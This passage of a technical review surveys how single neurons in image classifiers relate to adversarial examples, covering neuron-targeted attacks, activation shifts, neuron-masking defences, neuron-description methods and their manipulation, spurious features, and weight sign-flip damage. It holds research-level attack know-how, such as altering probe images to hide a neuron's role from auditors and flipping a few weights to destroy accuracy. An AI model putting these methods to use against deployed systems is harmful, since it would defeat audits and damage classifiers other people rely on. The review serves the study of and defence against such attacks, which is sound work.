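- Run the network on the original image, but give the target neuron its activation from the adversarial image. If the label changes, that neuron's movement was enough. In the penultimate layer this requires no extra run, because it is sufficient to check whether the neuron moved past its tie point.
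- Repeat the attack with target outputs that have nothing to do with any neuron, such as a tie with the same rival and every other logit unchanged. If this works equally well, choosing a neuron added nothing.

The paper includes none of these. *SteerTrace* (2026) uses the first, but with groups of neurons and on models that control robots partly by predicting video. It restored 1,024 neurons, 0.36% of those in the layers examined, to their unattacked values. In one model, restoring the neurons with the highest attribution scores in the part that handles future frames removed 80.6% of the attack's intended effect. Restoring the same number of random neurons removed at most 4% in any model. Restoring the neurons whose activations had changed most removed far less than restoring those chosen by attribution, so a large change in a neuron's activation is weak evidence that the attack depends on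 it.

### Attacks whose loss contains only one neuron

A more direct way to attack a neuron is to put it in the loss and leave the network's output out. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, did this in a middle layer of VGG-16 that has 512 neurons. For each target neuron j, they trained a separate network, called a generator, to alter images so that the neuron's map changes as much as possible:

$$\text{maximise} \;\; \lVert f^{j}(x) - f^{j}(x') \rVert_2^2$$

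Here f^j is the map of neuron j, x is the original image and x′ is the generator's altered version, in which each pixel value can change by up to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The loss uses no labels or logits. Nakka and Alahi wanted the altered images to fool other networks, which the attacker can't inspect, so they tested the images on 41 ImageNet classifiers.

Older attacks try to change a whole layer at once. One such attack strongly disturbed a single neuron and moderately disturbed a handful of others, but left about 424 of the layer's 512 neurons (83%) largely unaffected. The eight most disturbed neurons all responded to similar circular textures, and the attack drew circular textures on every image. So an attack on a whole layer can concentrate on a few similar neurons without anyone choosing them.

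Nakka and Alahi first trained a generator for each of the 512 neurons on about 3% of ImageNet's training images, which took 15 minutes per generator. They kept the 40 generators that best fooled a separate network, DenseNet-121, and trained those fully. The table shows how often the altered images changed the label.

| Target networks | Best earlier attack | 1 neuron | 10 neurons | 40 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
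| 16 convolutional | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient designs | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

As with Suri and Evans, 10 neurons means 10 separate attempts, and the attack counts as successful on an image if any attempt works. The earlier attacks had only one attempt each, so only the one-neuron column is a fair comparison. Even there, some of the neuron attack's advantage may come from selection, because it is the best of 512 candidates. Using VGG-16 itself instead of DenseNet-121 to choose the generators changed the 40-neuron results by less than two percentage points.

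This attack targets one neuron but doesn't hold the others fixed, and a texture spread across the whole image will affect many of them. The other networks don't contain the VGG-16 neuron that the generator learned to disturb, so their labels must change because their own neurons respond to the same texture. The results are good evidence that a search targeting a single neuron can find a harmful image pattern, but they don't show that the pattern acts through a single neuron.

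*On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) attacks classifiers built on a public pretrained network by manipulating neurons in the pretrained part. Attacking several neurons together was significantly more effective than attacking one. Choosing the neurons at random gave inconsistent results, which the paper attributes to some neurons mattering much more than others.

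### Which neurons ordinary attacks move

Most attacks aren't designed to target particular neurons, so researchers have compared activations before and after an attack to find which neurons changed. Bau and colleagues took a photograph that their VGG-16 correctly labelled "ski resort" and altered it invisibly so that the network labelled it "bedroom". They used the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. The neurons that detect snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active. Neurons that detect beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph showed none of these.

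They repeated this with 1,000 images and various wrong labels. On average, the neurons that changed most were the ones that the ablation experiments had identified as most important to the original class or the new one.

One weakness of the comparison is that Bau and colleagues measured the absolute change in each neuron's peak activation. Important neurons may have larger activations than unimportant ones, in which case any disturbance would change them by a larger amount. Dividing each change by the neuron's ordinary variation would test this. The researchers also didn't restore the changed neurons to see whether the original label came back.

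Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, used average activations instead of peaks, because a few unusual images can dominate a peak. They also looked at failed attacks. They ran 50 steps of PGD against five adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the percentage change in the activations of each class's important neurons.

| Neurons important to | Change in successful attacks | Change in failed attacks |
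|---|---|---|
| The correct class | −33.3% | −48.3% |
| The new, wrong label | +32.6% | no new label |
| Other classes | +0.2% | −4.5% |
| No class | −0.2% | −11.7% |

The successful attacks follow the same pattern as the ski resort. Activity falls in the neurons for the correct class, rises by about as much in those for the wrong class, and hardly changes elsewhere. The failed attacks reduce activity in the correct class's neurons even more, yet the label stays the same. Apparently, an attack has to strengthen a particular rival class as well as weaken the correct one. This is consistent with the fact that the margin between two classes depends on both logits.

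The networks behind these averages differ widely. Successful attacks lowered the activations of the correct class's neurons by 62.7% in one network but by only 17.8% in another. Kulkarni and Weng write that failed attacks lower the activations of all neurons, but in two of their five networks the activations of neurons for other classes rose, by 5.1% and 13.4%. The successful and failed attacks also involve different images, and the images on which attacks failed may have had wider margins from the start.

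*DeepProv* (2025) compares attacked and ordinary images by tracing which neurons contribute most to the output. In a small network for handwritten digits, it associated about 98% of the influential neurons with one-step attacks. The share was about 50% for PGD on a small CIFAR-10 network and about 80% for another attack on a ResNet-18. Each figure comes from a different attack on a different network, so they can't show which attack involves the most neurons. They suggest that networks often rely on different neurons for attacked images than for ordinary ones.

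### A few neurons or many features

Some recent work suggests that attacks spread their effect across many neurons. Gorton and Lewis connect adversarial examples with superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that combines several neurons. With more features than neurons, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a similar argument, and both papers call this overlap interference.

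Overlaps between features are normally small enough to ignore, but an attacker can make them add up. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each. Raising one of the others by 0.2 adds 0.01 to the first feature, but raising all 100 by that amount adds 1.0. A search over pixels can find such a combination even though ordinary images almost never produce it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained sparse autoencoders on a ResNet-18. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. In the last stage of the ResNet, an ordinary ImageNet photograph activated 126 features on average. A PGD attack raised the average to 351. In the stage before, it rose only from 73 to 101.

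Their account predicts this increase, but it could also arise because a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary images may need more features to describe any unusual set of activations, whatever caused the wrong label. The one-step attack, however, activated 128 features in the last stage, almost the same as an unaltered image. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to PGD being better at exploiting interference. It would help to count features separately for images on which the one-step attack succeeded and failed.

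Gorton and Lewis's result doesn't necessarily conflict with Nakka and Alahi's finding that one attack left 83% of a layer's neurons largely unaffected. Nakka and Alahi measured neurons in a middle layer of VGG-16, under an attack that draws a single texture. Gorton and Lewis counted features, which are combinations of neurons, near the end of a ResNet, under PGD. The number of components an attack affects depends on the layer, the attack and whether one counts neurons or features.

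### How the change builds up from layer to layer

An attack's pixel changes are too small to see, but they grow into large changes in the last layers. Zhang and colleagues measured this growth in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, using the same ratio of change to clean map as before. Even when PGD could change each pixel value by only 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, the ratio rose from 0.47 in the tenth convolutional layer to 0.65, 0.83 and then 1.08 in the thirteenth, where the change was about as large as the original activations. In an adversarially trained network, the ratio in the last layer was 0.11.

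In the ordinary network, tiny pixel changes already have most of the effect on the last layer that larger ones do. Raising the limit on pixel changes from 1 to 8 less than doubled that layer's ratio, to the 1.88 given earlier. Accuracy also fell sharply under small changes, from 91.1% to 20.6% at a limit of 2. In the adversarially trained network, raising the limit from 1 to 8 increased the ratio sixfold, nearly in proportion to the pixel changes.

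In the ordinary network, the ratio grew from layer to layer under PGD, but under random noise it peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then began to climb again. Early filters seem to pick up random noise strongly, and the next layers then remove much of it, whereas PGD searches for pixel changes that later layers won't remove.

Zhang and colleagues attacked images towards ten different wrong labels and listed the most disturbed neurons for each label. The ten lists were very similar in the early layers but differed a lot in the late layers. They attribute this to early layers detecting edges and textures that every class uses, while late layers detect things specific to a few classes. The difference in late layers is unsurprising, because raising the logit for "frog" requires different penultimate neurons from raising the logit for "truck".

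Researchers also tested whether the neurons that attacks disturb most matter, by scaling down the activations of the top 10%. When these activations were reduced to 70% of normal strength, the network could no longer classify ordinary images, whereas weakening an equal number of other neurons had little effect. At 95%, accuracy on ordinary images was about the same whichever group was weakened, but the network withstood attacks better when it was the sensitive neurons. With further weakening, it withstood attacks worse than the network with other neurons weakened, because it was losing the ability to classify any images. The network therefore needs the neurons that attacks disturb most to classify ordinary images, and weakening them improves resistance to attacks only within a narrow range.

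The middle of a network can retain information about the correct class even when the final label is wrong. In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the average activations of each CIFAR-10 class after every block of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-20 to check which class an image most resembled at each stage. Ordinary images moved steadily closer to their own class. Attacked images started near the correct class and drifted towards the wrong one, mainly in the later blocks.

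Sun and colleagues used this to recover labels. If an image didn't resemble any class closely enough along its whole path, they treated it as attacked and chose its label by a vote among three middle blocks.

| Network | Ordinary images, normal label | Ordinary images, new method | Attacked images, normal label | Attacked images, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.0% | 82.8% | 4.9% | 44.2% |
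| ResNet-18 | 92.2% | 80.0% | 4.9% | 46.1% |

The recovery is real for these images, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that ordinary networks are inherently robust. Sun and colleagues created the attacks to fool the network's normal output, not to disturb the middle blocks any further once the final label was wrong. An attacker who knew about the vote could target those blocks instead. The researchers also chose the three blocks by measuring which did best on attacked images, so the method did use some information about the attack.

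### Removing the neurons that an attack uses

If an attack works through a few neurons, removing them should stop it. Ghorbani and Zou tested this on Inception-v3 with the Shapley method from the previous section. They used PGD to push each ImageNet image towards a randomly chosen wrong label, changing pixel values by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Then they scored every neuron by its contribution to the difference between the attack's success rate and the network's accuracy on clean images. A high score means that a neuron contributes more to the attack's success than to accuracy on clean images.

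Removing the 16 highest-scoring neurons, fewer than one in a thousand, reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and accuracy on clean images from 74% to 67%. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the exact label chosen for that image. With 1,000 labels, random guessing would match that label 0.1% of the time, so the old adversarial images now produced the intended label no more often than chance. The altered network also classified many of them correctly again.

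The rank correlation between neurons' vulnerability scores and their Shapley values for ordinary accuracy was only 0.3. This is partly a result of the scoring, and it understates how much accuracy and vulnerability depend on the same neurons. The vulnerability measure subtracts accuracy, and because Shapley values add up across measures, this subtracts each neuron's accuracy value from its score. Neurons that contribute to both accuracy and the attack therefore rank lower.

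The experiment is less conclusive about how attacks work in general. PGD had fitted each image to the exact weights of the original network, so other kinds of damage to the network might also have made the images fail. A useful comparison would be to remove other groups of neurons that also lower accuracy by 7 points, and see whether the old images still work. Ghorbani and Zou's test with conductance comes fairly close. Removing the top 20 neurons by conductance reduced the attack's success as much, so the old images can also fail after a less careful choice of neurons, but accuracy on clean images fell much further, to 53.2%.

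Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that a new PGD attack on the altered network still works. The original attack relied on the 16 neurons, but an attack can also produce a wrong label by other routes through the network. *SteerTrace* found a similar dependence on the attack in one of its robot models. Restoring 1,024 neurons in the future-frame part removed 80.6% of the first attack's effect, but only 25.3% of the effect of a second attack that took a different route through the network.

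Adversarial images made on other networks give slightly stronger evidence that the 16 neurons are a general weakness. The images' success rate fell by 37% on average after the neurons were removed, though most of them still worked. They had never been fitted to Inception-v3, so the removal can't have lowered their success rate by spoiling such a fit.

### Masking neurons for each image

A fixed list of neurons to remove can't match every attack, so Kulkarni and Weng choose a new set for each image as the network runs. Their three-step defence builds on the shift they had measured, in which activity moves from the correct class's neurons to a rival class's.

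1. Before any images arrive, rank the neurons in the penultimate layer by their importance to each class. One way is to remove each neuron in turn and record how far the class's logit falls.
2. Run the image through the network with a little random noise added, to get a provisional label.
3. Run the image again, but mask nearly all the neurons except the most important ones for the provisional label. The output of this second run decides the final label.

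On CIFAR-10 they kept 50 of the 512 or 640 neurons, depending on the network, and on ImageNet they kept 750 of 2,048. All the networks had already gone through adversarial training. The table compares accuracy before and after masking for three of the networks. AutoAttack is a standard series of strong attacks.

| Network | Clean images | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.2% → 79.9% | 51.1% → 54.9% | 51.0% → 52.3% |
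| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 85.4% → 85.2% | 56.2% → 59.6% | 56.1% → 57.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.1% → 64.1% | 34.6% → 37.4% | 34.6% → 35.5% |

The last column is the harder test because it includes adaptive attacks, which are designed against the defence. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all nine attacks. The defence's obvious weak point is the provisional label, because if an attacker fools the unmasked network, the defence keeps the wrong class's neurons and masks the right ones. Kulkarni and Weng therefore included six attacks prepared on the undefended network. Against the full set, the gain shrinks from about 3 or 4 points to between 1 and 2 on CIFAR-10, and to less than 1 on ImageNet.

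In further tests on the WideResNet, masking the right neurons and adding noise together raised worst-case accuracy from the undefended network's 56.12% to 57.88%. Masking without noise gave no gain, because attacks on the provisional label then work every time, and noise without masking gave only 56.14%. Keeping 50 random neurons for each class gave 56.15%, so the choice of neurons matters.

A gain of 1 or 2 points is small, but three earlier defences that also act while the network is running did worse in the same test, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.5. Masking also needs only two runs of the network per image.

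On CIFAR-10, the second run masks more than 90% of the layer, including most of the neurons whose activations a successful attack would normally raise for the rival class. Yet the worst-case attacks still succeed on nearly all the images they fooled before. Some evade the mask by changing the provisional label. Others can lower the activations of the 50 remaining neurons, or raise those of any that also support a rival.

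## What influential neurons respond to and why those features are brittle

Knowing what a neuron responds to can help predict a classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs, although an attacker can search for harmful pixel changes without that knowledge. If a neuron that supports "dumbbell" responds to bare arms, for example, the classifier may mislabel an unaltered photograph of a dumbbell lying on the floor. Researchers have several ways to find out what a neuron responds to, and some have used the results to make classifiers fail in ways they predicted.

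### Finding a neuron's preferred pattern

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the network and look at those that activate the neuron most. Ghorbani and Zou did this for the neurons with the highest Shapley values in Inception-v3. In early layers, these neurons distinguished white from black, or vertical stripes from smooth surfaces. In later layers, some responded to how colourful or crowded the picture was.

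Photographs contain many things at once, so the top images may fit several explanations of what the neuron responds to. A second method synthesises an image instead. It starts from random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the neuron's activation, applying small shifts and blurs between adjustments. The result exaggerates whatever the neuron responds to, but it often looks unnatural and a person still has to interpret it.

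A third method compares the neuron's activity with labelled image regions, as Bau and colleagues did with VGG-16. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, applied it to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They stretched each neuron's map to the size of the image and kept only the positions where activation was in the neuron's top 0.5% across all images. If M is the set of those positions and C is the set of positions that people have labelled with some concept, such as "water", the score is

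$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If M has 100 positions, C has 300 and they share 80, the score is 80/320 = 0.25. The concept with the highest score becomes the neuron's label.

Single concepts can be misleading, so Mu and Andreas also searched for combinations joined by AND, OR and NOT. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", but a longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Allowing up to ten concepts raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099. Both numbers are low, partly because M covers only 0.5% of positions. A concept that covers 5% of them can't score above 0.1, even if the neuron never responds to anything else. The search is also limited to a fixed list of concepts. For a neuron that responds to vertical rails, it returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because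 the list had no entry for rails.

Newer methods write descriptions in ordinary language. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, explain how one of them, MILAN, chooses its wording. It takes the set E of images that activate the neuron most and looks for the description c with the highest value of

$$\log p(c \mid E) - \log p(c)$$

The first term is high when the description fits those images. The second penalises descriptions that people would use for almost any neuron. Other methods use a model trained on images and captions to find the words that best match the top images.

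Most of these methods look only at a neuron's highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) criticises this as incomplete and describes several ranges of activation separately. The omission matters for misclassification because moderate activations also affect the logits. These methods may label a neuron "bus" if it responds strongly to buses and moderately to many other things, even though most of its effect on the logits comes from the other things.

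### Arms, igloos and blue water

Ghorbani and Zou found that the neurons that matter most for recognising dumbbells in Inception-v3 include one that responds to dumbbell shapes and another that responds to people with visible arms. They suggest that the second exists because dumbbells and arms so often appear together in photographs. If so, the network should do worse on dumbbells without people, and may classify images of arms alone as dumbbells, but they didn't test either prediction.

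Mu and Andreas did test such predictions. The neurons they studied feed the logits almost directly, so they looked for neurons that had a large weight to a class but a description that didn't fit that class. They then edited a photograph by hand to exploit the mismatch.

- A neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room".
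- A neuron that supports "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. Making the water blue changed the label from "swimming hole" to "grotto".

They call these copy-and-paste adversarial examples. Unlike the changes PGD makes, these changes are easy to see, and a person can design them without computing a gradient.

Some of the edits also worked on other networks trained on Places365. Blue water produced "grotto" in several of the networks tested, which suggests that the training photographs link water colour to the label. The igloo edit didn't transfer, so that mistake is probably specific to the one ResNet-18. If the pasted object is too small, the label usually doesn't change. With a large enough object, the igloo edit was fairly reliable, but a similar edit meant to get a street labelled as a fire escape was less so.

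These are a handful of chosen examples, and Mu and Andreas give no overall success rate for image edits. They also didn't hold the neuron at its original activation, so the igloo could have caused the error by changing other neurons. They warn against treating the descriptions as causal proof.

### Written words that change the label

CLIP, which matches images with captions, can also classify images. A researcher writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text that best matches the image. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models. Many of these neurons respond to a thing and also to its written name. For example, one responds to pictures of Spider-Man and also to the word "spider".

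A network with such neurons can mistake a label for the thing it names. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, links one such error to a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the text "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP label it a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words can also fool CLIP.

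Here a neuron's description led directly to a successful attack, which is good evidence that the description is at least partly right. The attack doesn't show that the finance neuron was enough by itself, since written text may affect many other neurons that respond to words. The available labels also contribute to these errors, which are much less common when the options are worded more carefully, for example when one mentions an object with a paper sign on it. CLIP apparently retains information about both the object and the sign, but when each label names a single object, no label covers both.

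### Images built from unrelated meanings

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, automated the search for such mistakes in a CLIP vision transformer. They measured only the part of a neuron's effect that passes through later attention layers directly to the output, because the rest of the network compensates when a neuron is missing. In one layer, replacing these partial effects with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, while replacing the neurons' activations reduced it only to 52.3%.

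Each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of images, and pushed the output in roughly one direction. Because CLIP represents images and text in the same space, that direction could be described as a weighted sum of words. The words were often unrelated. For example, one neuron pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

To make a classifier confuse two classes, the researchers took the 100 neurons that did most to separate them, collected the words with the greatest weight in those neurons, and removed synonyms of the wrong class. A language model then wrote scenes that combined the remaining words with the correct class, and an image generator drew them. The researchers discarded by hand any image that lacked the correct object or contained the wrong one. The table shows how many images out of 100 CLIP misclassified when choosing between the two classes, averaged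 over three runs.

| Classes | 100 random neurons | Words closest to the wrong class | 100 selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog, deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird, frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship, truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship, automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The descriptions clearly contain useful information, since words from random neurons almost never worked. The gain over choosing similar words is less certain for birds and frogs, where results varied by several images between runs. Even the selected words failed on at least three-quarters of images in every pair. The experiment is also weak evidence about any single neuron, because each prompt was based on 100 neurons.

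### Backgrounds and bystanders in ImageNet

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) looked for the same kind of problem across many ImageNet classes. They examined penultimate-layer neurons in an adversarially trained network. For each neuron important to a class, they showed people the images that most activated it, with the activating region highlighted, and asked whether that region was part of the object or something that merely tends to appear with it. For "band aid", one of the neurons responded to fingers. Singla and Feizi then used the neurons' activation maps to mark these regions in many more images, and found that several popular classifiers relied heavily on them.

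In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a feature that helps recognise a class is enough to produce the label by itself. They collected photographs that contained the accompanying feature but not the object. Classifiers labelled bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds, and graffiti without trains as freight cars. This is stronger evidence that the feature can produce the label than a map of where a neuron responds, because the object isn't there to explain the label. However, they found the features by analysing combinations of neurons in the penultimate layer, so the results don't show that one neuron is responsible for each error.

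Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, went further by producing a label from pieces of images of other classes. For each ImageNet class, they took up to 60 images that the network assigned to it and found six patterns of activity in the last convolutional layer that supported the label. Each pattern is again a combination of neurons. For each pattern, they searched the 50,000 validation images for the 74×74-pixel crop that matched it best. They then stacked the six crops into one tall image and gave it to the network.

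For "basketball", the crops came from images that the network had labelled balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden spoon and rugby ball, but it labelled the stack "basketball". The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes this worked for, first with crops from any image and then only with crops from images that had received a different label.

| Network | Crops from any image | Crops from images with another label |
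|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 72.8% | 42.9% |

A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time, so even 42.9% is far above chance. The networks evidently can classify a collection of parts as an object even when the image contains no whole object. Adversarial training seems to help, but less than the comparison suggests, because the adversarially trained network also did worse with crops from its own class, which means it recognises fewer of these odd, tall images in general.

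Another weakness of the test is that Herdt and Otero Baguer excluded images by the label the network gave them, not by the correct label. A photograph of a basketball that the network had mistaken for a volleyball could therefore still supply a crop, so the stack might contain part of a real basketball. Sorting the images by their correct labels would make the result easier to interpret.

### How stable the descriptions are

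All these predictions depend on the descriptions, which can change even when the neuron doesn't. Srivastava and colleagues added random noise to the probe images, which are the images used to describe neurons, and reran the description methods without changing the network. The table shows the share of descriptions that changed in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. Network Dissection is the method that assigns labels by overlap.

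| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps, and the images look the same to a person. Srivastava and colleagues emphasise that noise this small can change the concepts assigned to up to 28% of neurons in deeper layers, but that figure applies to MILAN. Network Dissection was nearly five times as stable at the same noise level, and none of its labels changed in one middle layer.

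The MILAN figure also depends on what counts as a change. Two written descriptions are rarely identical, so the researchers used an automatic similarity score and chose a cutoff by reading 500 pairs. In another of their experiments, a change from "plants" to "green grass" scored below the cutoff and so counted as a different description. Some of the 28.7% may therefore be changes of wording that wouldn't mislead anyone. Others may be near-ties. A neuron's description, like an image's label, is whichever option scores highest, so a small disturbance can change it when the top scores are close.

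Deliberate changes to the probe images were much more effective than noise. Srivastava and colleagues used projected gradient descent to alter the images so that a neuron responded less to its original concept and more to another. They altered fewer than 10% of the images and changed each pixel value by at most 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. This changed the Network Dissection label of 96% of neurons tested in the last convolutional layer, and gave 49% of them the exact label the researchers wanted. One neuron's label changed from "bus" to "bed". Labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials were easier to change than those for colours and textures. Someone who supplies the probe images could therefore hide from an auditor what a neuron responds to.

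### Checking a description with new images

A description of a neuron based on existing photographs is a hypothesis, which newer methods test by generating images. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) generate pictures of the proposed concept and measure how often they strongly activate the neuron. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the images that activated it most suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated pictures of the beards strongly activated the neuron only 26% of the time, compared with 98% for the coats, so the method rejected "small round beards" as a description.

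In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, concepts from this method had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 45% to 58% for six earlier methods. The comparison favours the new method, because that method discards concepts that fail this same test and skips neurons without a clear preference. The low rates for the older methods are still worrying, since roughly half of the generated pictures didn't strongly activate the neuron they were supposed to describe.

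*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of each test to improve the next guess about what a neuron responds to. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation is the score. The language model receives the scores and proposes another concept, for ten rounds. One neuron was first labeled "pool table" but responded more strongly to weightlifting. On average, about a quarter of the final concepts were missing from the fixed word lists that other methods use.

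On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a picture of LINE's concept activated the neuron more than a control image about 97% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for three other methods. But this test again uses generated pictures, which LINE optimises for. Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked whether a neuron's activation across images rose with how well each image matched the description, as judged by a separate model. The average correlation was only about 0.08 for LINE and lower still for the other three. A description can therefore correctly identify what activates a neuron most yet explain very little of its behaviour on ordinary images.

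### Neurons that respond to something missing

Even a correct description of what activates a neuron leaves out what suppresses it. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons whose activation falls when a particular pattern appears. For example, a neuron with a positive weight to a red-fur detector and a negative weight to a spaniel-snout detector would be most active when there is red fur and no spaniel snout. Such a neuron would help a network tell an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel.

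The images that activate a neuron most can't show which pattern suppresses it, because they lack that pattern, so Hesse and colleagues looked at the images that activate a neuron least. They then took the 100 images that activated each neuron most, pasted a small patch into a corner of each, and measured the average activation again.

| Patch added | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
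| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| From the most activating images | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| From the least activating images | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Covering a corner with a random patch makes little difference, so the large fall in the last row must come from what that row's patches contain. Judging by eye from examples, the suppressing patterns often seemed to come from classes similar to the one the neuron supported, such as another breed of dog. The experiment measured activations and not labels, but it suggests that a visible object could also cause an error by switching off a neuron that supports the correct class.

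Hesse and colleagues also tested patches that matched the NOT terms in formulas from Mu and Andreas's method. These patches lowered activation no more than random patches did, because NOT in those formulas means only that the neuron's active regions don't overlap with the concept. In the swimming-hole example, the neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and the label changed as predicted when the water turned blue. But the formula doesn't show that blue suppresses the neuron, and other neurons may have caused the change.

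The absence of a background feature can also become a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. A standard correction stopped the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". When the researchers put patches beside malignant lesions instead, the network recognised only 17% of them, apparently because it still used the lack of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Correcting for both the presence and the absence of a patch raised this to 43%.

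### Patterns people can see and patterns they can't

Arms, igloos, bird feeders and written words are visible features that mislead a classifier because they appear with an object in the training images or because the network responds to them as it does to the object. A person who knows about the link can make sense of the wrong label.

Non-robust features are patterns that help predict the label on ordinary images but can be changed without changing what a person sees. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) demonstrated them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered each training image invisibly until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. The images looked mislabeled to a person, yet a new network trained only on them classified unaltered test images far better than chance. The invisible changes must have contained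 patterns that are also present in real images of the chosen classes.

That experiment concerns whole networks and doesn't identify any neuron. The description methods are unlikely to reveal features that people overlook, because a person looking at top-activating images will name something visible, and so will a program with a list of words. A neuron labelled "bus" might respond partly to a bus's shape and partly to a fine texture that nobody notices.

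Some evidence suggests that individual neurons respond to invisible changes. When Srivastava and colleagues turned a "bus" neuron into a "bed" neuron, the photographs looked the same but activated the neuron differently. The bed neurons in Bau and colleagues' network responded to an altered image of a ski resort that contained no beds. But neither experiment shows that the patterns the neurons responded to predict labels on ordinary images, as Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features requires. Evidence from single neurons therefore supports the visible kind of brittleness much better, although most of the successful tests of that kind involved groups of neurons or a few chosen examples.

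Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes, so it should reduce the network's use of non-robust features. But it does not discourage reliance on accompanying features, such as fingers next to a bandage. Singla and Feizi found such features in an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network that Herdt and Otero Baguer tested still classified stacks of borrowed parts as the intended class for 42.9% of classes.

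The two kinds of brittleness can also meet in one neuron. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, show how training can blend several robust features into one that is easy to disturb. Suppose a neuron's weights are the sum of n features, all perpendicular to each other and all of length L, and an image contains just one of them. The neuron's input is then L². The quickest way to reduce it is to move the image directly against the weights, whose length is L√n, so the input reaches zero after a distance of

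$$\frac{L^2}{L\sqrt{n}} = \frac{L}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a neuron that responds to only one feature can withstand a change of length L, one that combines 100 features can withstand only a tenth of that. The attack subtracts a little of all 100 features, including the 99 that aren't in the image, and each subtraction can be too small to see.

Li and colleagues proved that ordinary training leads to this kind of averaging in a two-class network with one hidden layer when the images fall into perpendicular clusters. More robust solutions exist for the same data, but training doesn't find them unless the labels distinguish the individual clusters. Photographs don't form such clean clusters, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, but the researchers observed similar averaging in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

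## Corrupted weights and neurons planted to force a label

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed an image or an activation and left the trained network's weights alone, but others have altered the network itself. Reversing a few well-chosen weights can make a classifier wrong about almost every image. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary images intact but forces a particular label whenever a certain pattern appears.

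### Reversing one or two weights

Changing just one of a filter's many weights changes its whole map. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025; revised journal version 2026), Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv reversed the signs of a few weights in 48 ImageNet classifiers, so that 0.8 would become −0.8. ResNet-50 lost 99.8% of its original accuracy after two changes, falling from 80.4% to about 0.2%, when random guessing would score 0.1%. It lost 99.4% after one change.

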